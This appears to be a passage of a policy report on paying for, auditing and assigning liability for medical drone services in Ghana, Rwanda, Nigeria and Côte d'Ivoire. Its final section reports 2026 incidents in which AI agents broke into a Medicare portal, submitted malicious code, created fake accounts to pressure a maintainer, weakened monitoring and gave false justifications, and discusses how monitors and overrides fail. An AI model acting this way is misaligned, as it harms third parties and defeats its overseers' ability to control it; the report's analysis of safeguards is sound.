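If the ministry responded to its review by banning all but emergency deliveries, a centre that had made 2,000 deliveries a month would make 80. The monthly bill would still be $88,000, or $1,100 per delivery. The ministry would also have to move the other 1,920 deliveries by road, which would add $19,200 a month at an invented price of $10 each.

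Under this contract, the minister's two complaints have opposite remedies. Restricting the drones to emergencies would make each delivery more expensive, while using them for routine items such as cough medicine lowers the average cost per delivery. The best reason to restrict routine orders is to keep stock for emergencies. To save money, the government has to change the fee or the number of centres.

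A fixed fee can be a reasonable bargain even if the cost per delivery is high, because it also pays for readiness. Ghana's $88,000 pays for a centre that can send blood at any hour, much as a town pays for a fire crew that is ready at night. But a fixed fee gives a drone operator no financial reason to fill one more order, so the buyer still needs to check that orders are filled. Other ways of paying have different weaknesses.

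| Payment | Who pays for a quiet month | What it can encourage | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per centre | The ministry | Clinics order freely; the operator avoids costly flights | Refused and delayed orders |
| Fee per delivery | The operator | The operator splits one order into several | Small, frequent packages to the same clinic |
| Fixed fee with deductions for failures | Mostly the ministry | The operator blames failures on others | The recorded reason for each failure |
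| Fee for better health | The operator | The operator takes credit for other programmes | What happened at similar clinics without drones |

For an emergency service, a fixed fee with deductions is probably the best of these. A ministry might withhold $50 for every valid order that the operator failed to deliver on time. If a centre received 2,000 orders and failed on 200, it would lose $10,000 of its $88,000, enough for a manager to notice but not enough to close the centre. The deduction should be higher for blood than for painkillers, or the operator could protect its income by filling the easy orders first.

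### What the buyer should be able to check

Deductions work only if both sides agree on what counts as a failure. Agreeing on performance measures was difficult in the USAID-funded project on Lake Malawi. The project's report lists flight data to collect but gives two different totals for completed flights. The difference hardly matters for a pilot project, but it would if each flight affected a payment.

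The most important choice in calculating the on-time rate is which orders to include in the denominator. Suppose clinics place 1,000 orders in a month. The centre turns down 250 because it has no stock and flies the other 750, of which 700 arrive on time. The national store caused 200 of the refusals by sending too little stock, and the operator caused the other 50 by losing track of its inventory.

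- The operator can accurately report that 93% of its flights arrived on time (700 of 750).
- The clinics received 70% of what they ordered on time (700 of 1,000).
- The operator delivered 87.5% of what it could have delivered on time (700 of 800).

The ministry should base its payments on the last figure and judge the whole supply system by the 70%. To calculate either, it needs a record of refused orders, which flight logs don't contain. A contract could entitle the ministry to receive the following data for each order every month.

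| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every request, including refusals and the reason | Demand that never reached the launch pad |
| Times of order, launch and receipt by the clinic | Delays before and after the flight |
| Flights that turned back, diverted or ended under a parachute | Reliability of the aircraft |
| Damaged, spoiled, expired and missing items | Losses, and whether they happened in storage or in transit |
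| Daily stock at the centre, and stock-outs at a sample of clinics | Whether more flights would help |
| Invoices, payments and overdue sums | Whether the ministry is keeping its side of the bargain |

The contract also needs to define terms such as "safety incident". When Zipline announced new American funding in November 2025, it claimed "zero safety incidents" in 1.8 million deliveries (Zipline, 2025). Many of its drones had come down by parachute, so the company evidently doesn't count those landings as incidents. A buyer may accept that definition, but it should do so knowingly and in writing.

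Most of these records start with the operator, so the ministry also needs a way to test them. A full audit of a busy centre would be expensive, but a small one can catch widespread errors. If 5% of the delivery records were false, the chance that a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

A district pharmacist could check 60 deliveries by telephoning clinics and comparing their stock books with the operator's records. If all 60 matched, systematic padding would be unlikely, though a few false entries could still have gone undetected. The auditor should choose the sample, and the operator should not know in advance which clinics will get a call.

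It is harder to check whether the price is fair. Igoe (2025) reports in *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations* that Zipline operates at cost in Africa and for profit in the United States. But "at cost" can mean the cost of running one Ghanaian centre, or it can also include a share of engineering costs in California, and the difference could be large. An open-book clause would let an accountant see which costs Zipline includes. The company might reasonably object to publishing them, so the accountant could work under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the fee was justified.

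Finally, the ministry needs a way to act on what it learns. Akandoh complained that the contract binds the government to continuous payments. A poor audit gives a ministry a better argument for reducing the fee or closing a centre, but the ministry can do neither unless the contract allows it. An annual review with a right to close a centre on, say, 90 days' notice would help. The operator would probably want a higher fee or a closing payment in return, because it has to recover what it spent on the building.

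### Who audits the newer contracts

Zipline announced the US State Department's three-year grant for its African expansion on the same day that Afriye announced the Ghanaian closures. If the department paid the full $150 million, and Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire paid the full $400 million in fees, the five governments would cover 73% of the total.

Zipline and the State Department call this "pay-for-performance". Igoe reports that the first payments become available when a government signs a contract and commits to paying for the service, so they depend on the government's signature rather than on Zipline's deliveries. According to Zipline, a government must also commit to an expansion that meets "agreed upon metrics for success", but the company did not name the metrics or anyone who would audit them. National Law Review quotes a description of the payments as "milestone-based".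 Later milestones could well depend on deliveries or health results, but outsiders cannot tell.

Donors have often built things that governments could not afford to run, so they have good reason to require a signed commitment, which forces a finance ministry to consider the running costs first. But Ghana signed one and still fell about $16 million behind. A donor could also release money for each new centre only after the government had paid its fees for the existing ones on time for a year.

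A donor should also check the evidence for itself. Zipline's announcement cites "independent research" showing that immunisation rates rose by 13 to 37 percentage points. The figures match those in the Western North study, which Zipline staff helped write.

Côte d'Ivoire signed its eight-year contract in December 2025, the month after the grant became public. According to allAfrica's *Cote d'Ivoire* (2026), American money will pay for the infrastructure and the state will pay for the service. The first phase covers four of the ten centres and should take 27 months. Oeil d'Afrique's *Drones médicaux en Côte d’Ivoire* (2026) pointed out that the government's announcement in September 2026 did not mention that the American gift was part of this larger scheme. Neither allAfrica's account of the announcement nor the summary by Gide, Zipline's law firm, mentions an independent auditor or payment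 by results, though the contract itself may provide for both.

These accounts don't give the fee either. At Ghana's rate, ten centres would cost about $10.6 million a year, or $84 million if all ten ran for the full eight years. The real total could be quite different, because most of the centres will open later and the American grant should lower the price. Caitlin Burton, who heads Zipline's African business, told Igoe that without the grant the company would have to charge governments more.

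Zipline's pilot centre at Daloa has delivered more than 3.55 million medical products to over 220 health facilities by the company's own count, *Côte d’Ivoire* reports. Nearly two million of these were single doses of vaccine, and 20,500, or about 0.6%, were units of blood products. The overall total rises with every box of small items and doesn't account for unfilled orders. The director of the hospital in Bouaflé gave *Le Monde* a more useful measure, saying that blood used to take at least three hours to arrive and now takes less than one. If the Ivorian government collected delivery times for blood from every hospital each month, it could begin to audit the service.

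Rwanda was expected to sign first under the American scheme, and by April 2026 it had an expansion agreement that includes drone deliveries in cities (Salter, *Zipline Rwanda*, 2026). In Ghana, President John Mahama rejected a separate American health agreement meant to replace lost aid (Graphic Online, *US, Ghana health pact humiliating*, 2026), and it is not clear whether this affects the money for drones. If Ghana does join the scheme, the State Department could end up paying for new centres in a country where existing ones closed for lack of funds. Reopening the closed centres would be cheaper, if the government could pay for them this time.

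### If the operator stops flying

Zipline is unlikely to run out of money soon. A fundraising round in November 2026 valued it at $21.5 billion, according to The STAT Trade Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026). But the company could leave a country without going bankrupt, as the Ghanaian closures showed. Investors funding growth in the United States may not support for long an African centre that earns no profit and whose customer is 30 months behind on payments.

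Côte d'Ivoire's contract is with Zipline SARL, a local limited-liability company. Unless the American parent company has guaranteed the contract, the state might have a claim only against the local company's assets. A ministry should ask for such a guarantee before it signs, because it will have little to offer in exchange afterwards.

Smaller operators are more likely to become insolvent. If Swoop Aero had failed while it was controlling its Malawi flights from Melbourne, the control system and many of the people who knew how to use it would have been on another continent. Even a planned change of operator can interrupt care, as happened on Lake Malawi in 2019 during the gap between two drone companies.

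A replacement company would struggle to take over Zipline's flights, because it would need its own aircraft and probably a new aviation permit. A clause that lets the ministry take over the service would therefore be of little use for the drones but much more useful for the warehouse, which has medicines, refrigerators and local staff who could send out deliveries by motorcycle the next morning. For that to work, the contract should state that the medicines belong to the government even if the operator is insolvent, give the ministry access to the building, and require the operator to send a copy of its stock records off-site every day.

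The government could set aside three months of fees, about $1.6 million for Ghana's six centres, to keep flights going during a payment dispute or a closure. Neither side could withdraw the money without the other's consent. The contract could also require the operator to notify the ministry and parliament's health committee once a bill is 60 days overdue, so that a debt can't grow unnoticed to 30 months of fees.

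The notice period should be at least as long as the alternative takes to start. If a ministry needs 30 days to hire vehicles and drivers, and its regional stores then take up to 21 days to fill an order, clinics need at least 51 days' warning. Afriye told parliament about the three Ghanaian closures on the day they were due to begin.

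## Paying for damage: liability, insurance and compensation

A contract settles what a ministry and a drone operator owe each other, but it may do nothing for a farmer whose roof was damaged by a drone, or a family whose relative died waiting for blood. They have to rely on the general law. A person injured by a falling aircraft can often claim under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, but the family normally has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the death.

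### Four possible claims

The table gives the usual requirements, which vary between countries.

| Claim against | What the claimant must normally prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, for damage on the ground | The drone, or something that fell from it, caused the damage; without strict liability, carelessness too | Collecting the money |
| Manufacturer | A defect caused the damage; in some countries, carelessness too | Getting access to the wreck, the data and an expert |
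| Hospital or health ministry | Care fell below an acceptable standard, and better care would probably have prevented the harm | Incomplete medical records |
| Insurer | The policy covers the event, and usually that the insured company is liable | Seeing the policy |

Zipline both builds and flies its drones, so someone who can claim against it as the operator rarely needs to prove a defect. A claim against the manufacturer matters more when the operator has no money or when another company's part failed. Proving such a claim can require laboratory work. In Zurich, investigators needed the wreck to explain why the parachute had failed, and a claimant would still have had to prove who was liable. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Nigeria Civil Aviation Regulations Part 21* (2023) includes requirements on manufacturers' declarations and records, which would give a claimant's lawyer some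 documents to request.

Drone insurance may pay only the company that lost the drone, and nothing to people harmed by the crash. The aviation policy in *Travel Insurance Product*, from the Rwandan insurer Prime Insurance, covers liability to third parties in a separate section from damage to the aircraft. In South Africa, a handful of insurers sell drone policies, which usually include third-party cover, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. A ministry should therefore ask an operator for the liability section of its policy and the sum it covers, rather than rely on a statement that its drones are insured.

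### The law in Ghana, Rwanda and Nigeria

Under Ghana's 2004 aviation law, an aircraft's owner had to pay for material loss or damage the aircraft caused while flying, taking off or landing. The victim did not have to prove negligence or intent. The same rule applied to damage caused by an article falling from the aircraft, which would include a box of medicine. The owner had a defence if the victim's own negligence caused the damage, and could recover the money from anyone else who was legally responsible, such as the maker of a faulty part.

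A new Civil Aviation Act replaced that law in 2024 (MyJoyOnline, *Parliament passes Ghana Civil Aviation Bill*). It is unclear whether the new Act repeats the old rule, but it incorporates three international conventions on damage that aircraft cause to third parties, according to Legal 500's *Ghana* (2025), a guide by the Ghanaian law firm Asiedu & Yorke. One deals with unlawful interference, such as hijacking. The other two cover ordinary accidents and impose strict liability, so a Ghanaian court would have good grounds for doing the same. An operator would also struggle to argue that aviation law doesn't apply to a drone that nobody was flying, since the Ghana Civil Aviation Authority's drone directive covers fully autonomous aircraft.

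Ghana's insurance rule is weaker. According to Legal 500, the Act requires a valid insurance certificate for every aircraft flying into or out of the country but sets no minimum for third-party cover. A medical drone normally takes off and lands inside Ghana, so on a literal reading the requirement may not apply to it. The health ministry can instead require insurance, and specify the amount, in the operator's contract.

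Rwanda's main aviation law has no obvious equivalent of Ghana's liability rule. *Law N°20/2018 of 29/04/2018 Establishing Regulations Governing Civil Aviation* (2018), published in Rwanda's Official Gazette, has 116 articles, ten of them on drone offences, but none with a heading on liability for damage on the ground. A farmer would probably have to claim under the general civil law. Rwanda's legal system is based partly on Belgian law, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Belgian law has traditionally made the keeper of a defective object pay for the damage it causes. If a Rwandan court took that approach, the farmer would have to show that the drone was defective, but not that anyone had been careless.

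The 2018 law also limits the "state aircraft" category, which Rwanda once used for Zipline, to aircraft used by the head of state, the military, customs or the police. A contractor's medical drone should therefore count as civil. A drone owned by the health ministry would fit neither category, because the law defines civil aircraft as ones the state does not own. A ministry that wants its own fleet should resolve this gap before buying.

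### Did Rwanda drop its $1 million minimum?

Rwanda's January 2018 drone rules dropped a requirement for at least $1 million of liability insurance, according to CGTN Africa's *Rwanda opens skies for commercial drone flyers*. The report is plausible because the new rules removed other obstacles for commercial operators. But it is a single news article that cites no named official for the change and doesn't mention whether a lower minimum replaced the requirement.

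Rwanda may still require insurance even if it dropped the minimum. Olivier Dukuze, a music video director who uses drones, told CGTN Africa that third-party insurance cost between $928 and $1,160. Chambers' *Aviation Finance and Leasing 2025* (2025), a legal guide, explains that companies licensed to provide domestic or international air services in Rwanda must insure against third-party risks. That rule should cover a delivery company if Rwanda licenses it as an air service, but may not if the company has only a drone operator certificate.

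A single $1 million insurance minimum was a poor fit because it was a heavy burden for someone filming music videos but modest cover for a network flying dozens of drones. An authority could instead set the amount according to the drone's weight, the number of flights and the number of people below.

Nigeria probably has strict liability for damage caused by aircraft. Its *Civil Aviation Act 2006* contains a section on insurance, and section 49 covers "actions in trespass, nuisance and damage from aircraft". Section 49 very likely follows a section of British aviation law with a similar heading, which makes the aircraft's owner strictly liable. A new Act replaced the 2006 one in 2022, so a claimant's lawyer would need to confirm that the rule survived. An operator has to check the insurance clause in Nigeria's 2023 drone regulations (21.17.1.1) as well as the Act.

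### The Rome Convention

The oldest of the three conventions in Ghana's Act is the Rome Convention of 1952, in full *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties on the Surface*. A person on the ground has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage, and the operator then has to pay.

The convention defines the operator as whoever was using the aircraft at the time, including through employees or agents. An owner who lets someone else use the aircraft but keeps control of its navigation counts as the operator. Under this definition, Swoop Aero would have been the operator of the drones that its pilots flew in Malawi from Melbourne, even if a villager pressed the button for a return flight.

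In exchange for strict liability, the convention limits what the operator pays. For an aircraft weighing up to 1,000 kilograms, the limit is 500,000 gold francs, each equal to 65.5 milligrams of gold that is 90% pure:

500,000 × 0.0655 g × 0.9 ≈ 29.5 kg of pure gold

This limit was worth about $33,000 at the official 1952 gold price of $35 an ounce, and would be worth about $3.8 million at $4,000 an ounce. The convention requires courts to convert the sum using the gold value of the national currency, but currencies no longer have a fixed gold value. A judge's choice of method could therefore change the limit a hundredfold.

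The convention has bound Ghana since 2 September 2018, according to ICAO's *Status of Ghana with Regard to International Air Law Instruments*. It is less clear whether Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya are bound, but this would seldom decide a claim about a delivery drone, because the convention covers only damage in one member state by an aircraft registered in another. That excludes damage in Ghana by a drone registered there, and any damage by a drone registered in the United States, which never joined. Australia, where Swoop Aero is based, left in 2000.

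The convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, but not aircraft without a pilot on board. It could therefore apply if a civil drone from one member state drifted into another and came down there.

The other convention on ordinary accidents, from 2009, suits delivery drones better. It also normally covers only international flights, but a country can extend it to domestic ones. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Ghana and the Republic of the Congo have done so. The convention limits the operator's liability to roughly $1 million for an aircraft of up to 500 kilograms, but the limit applies only if the operator proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

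This convention is not in force internationally because too few countries have ratified it, but Ghana's parliament has put its text into the 2024 Act. A farmer's lawyer could argue that the text is therefore already Ghanaian law, while the operator could reply that a treaty not yet in force creates no duties. The farmer's argument seems slightly better, since Ghana's courts apply treaties through Acts of parliament, but a court would have to decide.

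A country can legislate without waiting for a treaty. Papua New Guinea's *Civil Aviation (Aircraft Operators' Liability)* Act gives the Rome Convention the force of law, extends its provisions to other damage on the ground, and makes insurance compulsory. An African parliament could do the same for domestic drone flights in a few clauses.

### A drone through the roof

Suppose a drone in Ghana loses power, descends under its parachute and breaks the roof of a farmhouse. A piece of roofing falls and breaks the farmer's arm. Repairing the roof costs $300, treating the arm costs $250, and the farmer loses $400 by missing ten weeks of work, for a total of $950.

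Under strict liability, the farmer has to prove that the drone caused the damage and what the damage cost. A photograph of the drone on the roof, a clinic record and a builder's bill would probably be enough. The farmer doesn't need the flight log, because the operator is liable whether a motor failed or the pilot made a mistake. The operator also has to pay even if the parachute worked as designed.

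Without strict liability, the farmer would have to show that the operator had been careless, perhaps by skipping an inspection or choosing a route over too many houses. The operator holds nearly all the evidence the farmer would need.

Even an easy claim may not be worth taking to court. If a lawyer charged $1,200 and the court made the operator pay half, a farmer who won $950 would keep $350 after paying the other $600. The operator could save money by offering $400 to settle, and could reasonably expect the farmer to accept.

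### Blood that arrives forty minutes late

Suppose instead that a woman is bleeding heavily after childbirth, and her hospital orders blood by drone. It arrives 40 minutes later than the operator promised, and she dies. The drone has hit nobody, so the rules on surface damage don't help her family. They have to prove that the operator had a duty to her, that it was careless, and that timely blood would have saved her.

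The operator's duty to the patient is uncertain because its contract is with the government. In countries with English-style common law, a person generally can't enforce a contract between other people. Ghana's contracts law of 1960 makes an exception for a contract meant to benefit an outsider, but the patient's family would need to see the contract to use that exception. They could also argue that the operator owed the patient a duty of care because the hospital had relied on the arrival time the operator promised.

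A late delivery doesn't prove that the operator was careless. The pilot may have been right to wait for a storm to pass, or the national blood bank may not have sent the centre enough blood. The operator could also argue that a car would have taken longer. In the Rwandan study, blood took about 50 minutes by drone on average and a median of two hours by road, so a drone that was 40 minutes late would still have arrived about half an hour before the typical car. The family's best reply would be that, without the promise, the hospital would have borrowed blood from a neighbouring hospital or moved the patient.

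Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose that 70 of 100 such patients would survive if the blood came on time, and 45 would survive if it came 40 minutes late. After late deliveries, 55 patients would die, and timely blood would have saved 25 of them. The chance that the delay made the difference in any one of these deaths is:

(70 − 45) ÷ (100 − 45) = 25/55 ≈ 45%

Common-law courts usually ask whether the delay was more likely than not to have caused the death. Here the probability is 25/55, or about 45%, for each patient who died, so all 55 families would lose, even though the delay killed 25 patients. If 80 patients would have survived with timely blood, the probability would be 35/55, or about 64%, and all 55 families would pass this part of the test. A claim could therefore depend on a survival estimate that small hospitals don't have the data to make.

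French courts can instead compensate a family for the lost chance of survival, in proportion to how large that chance was. Côte d'Ivoire's civil law comes from France, so a family there might receive part of the damages where a Ghanaian family received nothing.

Ghana's air transport rules offer another way to claim compensation, but the sum would be very small. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Rights Protection*, the 2024 Act applies a modified version of the Montreal Convention of 1999, the main treaty on airlines' liability, to domestic flights. The treaty makes a carrier liable for delayed cargo, but usually for no more than about $35 a kilogram. If a court treated the blood as cargo and Ghana's domestic version used the same limit, compensation for a full load of 1.7 kilograms would usually be no more than about $60. The claim would belong to the hospital or the ministry, since the patient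 was not a party to the shipment.

The family may have a better claim against the hospital, which clearly owed its patient a duty of care. If staff noticed the bleeding late or ordered the wrong blood type, that could be negligence regardless of how the drone performed. But the family would still have to prove causation, and the hospital, the blood bank and the operator could each blame the other two.

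### Collecting the money

Winning a claim doesn't guarantee payment. The contracts between governments and operators are mostly unpublished, and they may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. If the ministry has indemnified the operator, taxpayers will pay for the farmer's roof, and the operator has less reason to prevent crashes. An indemnity should not stop the farmer from suing, but it changes who will defend the case. Governments could publish these clauses without revealing anything about the aircraft.

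Donors are harder to sue than companies because the United Nations and its agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, and foreign governments are immune for many official acts. UNICEF and the British and American governments have funded drone services in Malawi. Their immunity would not normally protect a private company they paid to fly the drones, so a claimant should start with the operator.

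Many operators keep their money and most of their property abroad, and a judgment from one country is not automatically enforceable in another. In Ghana, according to Legal 500, a claimant has six years to register a judgment from a country with a reciprocal arrangement, but has to start a new case if the judgment comes from anywhere else. A Ghanaian farmer trying to collect from a company overseas would have to meet the conditions set by the company's country.

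Claimants may also be unable to seize the drones. Under Rwandan law, a local company's creditors generally can't seize an aircraft that it leases rather than owns, according to Chambers' *Aviation Finance & Leasing 2026* (2026). A foreign owner is also generally not liable for damage if the lease makes the local company fully responsible for operation, maintenance and insurance. An operator could therefore have its Rwandan subsidiary carry all the liability and own almost nothing. A lease must state who has operational control and who is responsible for insurance, according to Chambers, so the authority could ask for a copy before it issues a permit.

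Insurance is the best protection when a local company has too few assets to pay for damage, but only if the insurer can pay. Small insurers often pass large risks to a foreign reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. In Ghana, according to Legal 500, a clause requiring the reinsurer to pay the insured company directly would probably be enforceable. This would help if the local insurer failed. The Rome Convention also lets an injured person sue the insurer directly when the operator is bankrupt, a right that a domestic drone law could copy.

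Missing records matter much more in the blood case than in the roof case. The family needs the times of the order, launch and delivery, the reason for the delay, and a record of what the operator told the hospital. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority expects certified operators to file a form within 24 hours of an accident or incident and another form every quarter, but a flight that arrives safely but late may not count as an accident or incident. The hospital should therefore record the promised and actual arrival times itself.

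### Has anyone been paid?

It is unclear whether anyone in these countries has received compensation for damage by a medical drone, through a court or an informal settlement. An obvious case to check is that of the villager in Malawi whom a drone reportedly injured.

A Rwandan airline case gives some idea of how a court might approach a serious claim. In *Sebatware et al v. RwandAir* (2015), relatives sought damages for a passenger's death in a plane crash. Rwanda's Supreme Court held that the carrier was liable unless it proved that something other than the accident had caused the death. That moved the hardest part of the case, proving the cause of death, from the relatives to the airline. But the rule came from a treaty that protects passengers, and neither the farmer nor the patient was a passenger. The case was registered in 2013 and decided in July 2015, so the final appeal alone took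 at least a year and a half, longer than most farmers could wait for a roof.

Operators could pay small claims without a change in the law. They already have to send someone to collect a drone that comes down by parachute, and that person could photograph the damage, give the property owner a claim form and pay for urgent repairs. If companies already do this, they would have little reason to keep it secret, and they could show that the system works by publishing yearly totals of claims and payments.

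### Would strict liability discourage drone services?

Some operators and health officials may worry that strict liability would make life-saving flights too expensive. For damage on the ground, the cost is probably small. Suppose a network makes 100,000 flights a year and one in 1,000 ends in a parachute landing, the rate that Zipline's chief executive once gave for Rwanda. If five of those 100 landings each cause $500 of damage and one causes an injury costing $20,000, the total is:

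5 × $500 + $20,000 = $22,500 a year, or about 23 cents a flight

That would add about 1% at a busy Ghanaian centre, where the fixed fee works out at $22 a delivery. Claims ten times as large would add about 10%, which a ministry would notice but could probably afford. Insurance would spread the cost of a rare disaster, such as a drone hitting a school.

A small local company might find insurance harder to buy. It has no long record to show an insurer, and it can't spread one large premium over 100,000 flights. The government could arrange a shared policy for all licensed operators, with higher premiums for those that cause more damage. Exempting small companies from insurance would be a mistake, since their drones can injure people just as badly and they are less able to pay compensation.

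The worry is much more serious for late deliveries. Suppose 100 patients a year died after late deliveries, and the operator had to pay $50,000 for each death even without proof of fault. The payments would total $5 million a year, or $50 a flight, more than twice the present cost of a delivery at the busy centre. To avoid them, an operator might refuse orders for the sickest patients or launch into a storm rather than be late. It is therefore sensible to require proof of fault here, even though some deserving families will get nothing. Requiring the operator to give families its records would make claims fairer without giving the operator a reason to turn patients away.

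For damage on the ground, the best arrangement is probably strict liability with a quick first payment. Ghana's airline rules already provide a model. The 2024 Act provides for advance payments after a death or injury, and these payments do not count as an admission of liability, according to Mondaq's *Passenger Rights Under the Montreal Convention in Ghana*. A drone permit could require the operator to pay for repairs and medical treatment within, say, 14 days and then recover the money from any supplier at fault.

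Accepting the first payment should not require the farmer to give up the right to claim more, because a broken arm that looks minor in the first week can still keep someone from farming a year later.

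## Which safeguards would work for more capable AI agents

A delivery drone's software carries out a flight that people have already planned. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, usually carrying them out with software tools such as a web browser or an ordering system. A health service could tell an agent to keep its hospitals supplied with blood and let it decide which orders to place. The best evidence on whether drone safeguards would work for AI agents comes from two 2026 incidents outside medical delivery.

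### Two incidents in 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent broke in after failing to get non-public data from another government body, and retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

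OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. OpenAI apologised for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

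In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had asked the agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they had real internet access and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

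Nine of those ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That was nine of the model's 43 runs, compared with one of the 79 runs that used other models. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

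Both incidents are evidence of what can happen when an agent has powerful tools and only its instructions keep it on task. They happened during training or testing with safeguards off, so a health ministry can't use them to estimate how often a restricted agent would misbehave.

### Which drone safeguards carry over

Most of the drone safeguards are duties on organisations. A ministry can require insurance, a report within 24 hours and an audit without understanding how the machine works. A farmer whose roof is hit by a drone doesn't have to explain why the motor failed. Similarly, a hospital that runs out of blood because of an agent's orders shouldn't have to explain the model. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, but the same is true of hospital employees, and the law holds their employer responsible for what they do.

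Some drone safeguards may not carry over to more capable AI agents because they depend on how little a drone can do. A drone can turn, circle, land or open its parachute, so engineers can plan for each action. Nobody can list every action available to an agent with a web browser, and few people would have expected a question about medical spending to lead to a break-in. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may do more harm than letting it finish, and copies of one model can all make the same mistake. An agent may also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

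Both arguments are right about different safeguards.

| Safeguard | What makes it work | Does an AI agent meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operating limits | Something outside the machine's control enforces them | Only if it works through a few narrow tools |
| Safe fallback | The system can stop at any point without causing harm | Sometimes, if someone designs the task that way |
| Human override | People have time to act, and the machine can't block them | Only if it works slowly and others control its access |
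| Flight log | The machine can't alter the record, and someone reads it | Yes for its actions, but not for its reasons |
| Outside investigation | An independent investigator can get the evidence | Yes, if the supplier keeps the exact model |
| Duty to notify | Someone notices the event, and the rule covers it | Often not, because many failures are invisible |
| Named liable operator | One organisation controls the service and can pay | Yes, if the contract names one |
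| Staged expansion | The early stages resemble the later ones | Only partly |

### Limits, fallback and override

Limits on an AI agent have to hold even if the agent tries to get around them. The Medicare agent found a gap in the portal's security, whereas a drone does not look for gaps in its boundary. An instruction such as "use only public data" is even weaker than the portal's security, because it relies on the agent to apply it.

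An agent could pass a ministry's written test about its limits and still break them at work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the British incident by recreating the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, which is safer than leaving it on and forbidding its use.

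A fallback is harder to design for an agent than for a drone. Suppose an agent is switching a clinic from one medicine supplier to another. If it cancels the old order and then stops, the clinic gets nothing. If it places the new order first and stops before cancelling the old one, the clinic gets too much medicine, which is usually less harmful. Someone has to work out the safe sequence for every kind of task, and that sequence often costs money or requires spare stock.

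As with drones, humans can override an agent only if they have enough time, but an agent can place hundreds of orders while its supervisor reads one. AISI responded quickly, taking an hour after its security team noticed the transfers, but the agents had already been active before then. The team noticed data leaving the system, not anything the agents reported. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This will help only if the monitoring detects the improper use.

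Because people are slow, a supplier may offer a second agent to check the first. Suppose each agent misses one bad order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same bad order is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But if both run on the same model, the checker may share most of the first agent's blind spots. Suppose it misses eight in ten of the bad orders that the first one missed:

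0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

The second agent would then catch very few mistakes. As with the six-rotor drone, a spare is less useful the more often one cause disables both it and the original. A simple program that rejects any order above a fixed size would be a better check because it can't share the model's mistakes.

### Logs and investigations

An agent's log can contain both what the agent did and why. The ordering system can record the actions where the agent can't alter them, but the reasons usually come from the model, which makes them much less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An investigator should treat an agent's explanation as a clue to check against the recorded actions.

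OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach from its records weeks later, so the logging worked, but nobody had read the relevant records in time. A ministry that buys an agent should ask what the log contains, who reads it, and how soon.

Investigators have a big advantage with AI agents because they can test the same model again after an incident. The Swiss investigators could not fly the wrecked Zurich drone again, but Järviniemi and colleagues could put the same model back into a similar situation and watch what it did. This requires the exact version of the model with the same settings and tools. Suppliers replace models often, so a contract should require the supplier to keep each version available to investigators for, say, two years after its last use.

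Independence is harder to achieve. AISI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, which let readers compare them, but AISI was investigating a test it had run itself and Anthropic was assessing its own model. Australia already has an institution closer to an air accident investigator. Its Cyber Security Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) establishes a Cyber Incident Review Board and includes sections on the board's independence and on whether courts can use what companies tell it. A board like this could examine serious failures by AI agents if it had people who understood the models.

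The Australian parliamentary inquiry wants to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. These experts would hear about problems much earlier than investigators who are called in after harm has occurred. But they could come to depend on the company for information, as Rwanda's aviation authority did with Zipline, so they would need their own access to its records.

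### Who has to report, and how soon

Drone rules are usually stricter about reporting than AI rules, which mostly cover a few large developers or have yet to take full effect.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, drones | Certified operators | 24 hours | In use |
| Malawi, drones | Operators | 48 hours | In use when USAID described it |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | The system's provider | 2 to 15 days | Applies on paper, but to few systems, if any |
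| EU, largest general-purpose models | The model's developer | Without undue delay | In force |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in 2027 |
| Australia | AI companies | Not set | Planned |

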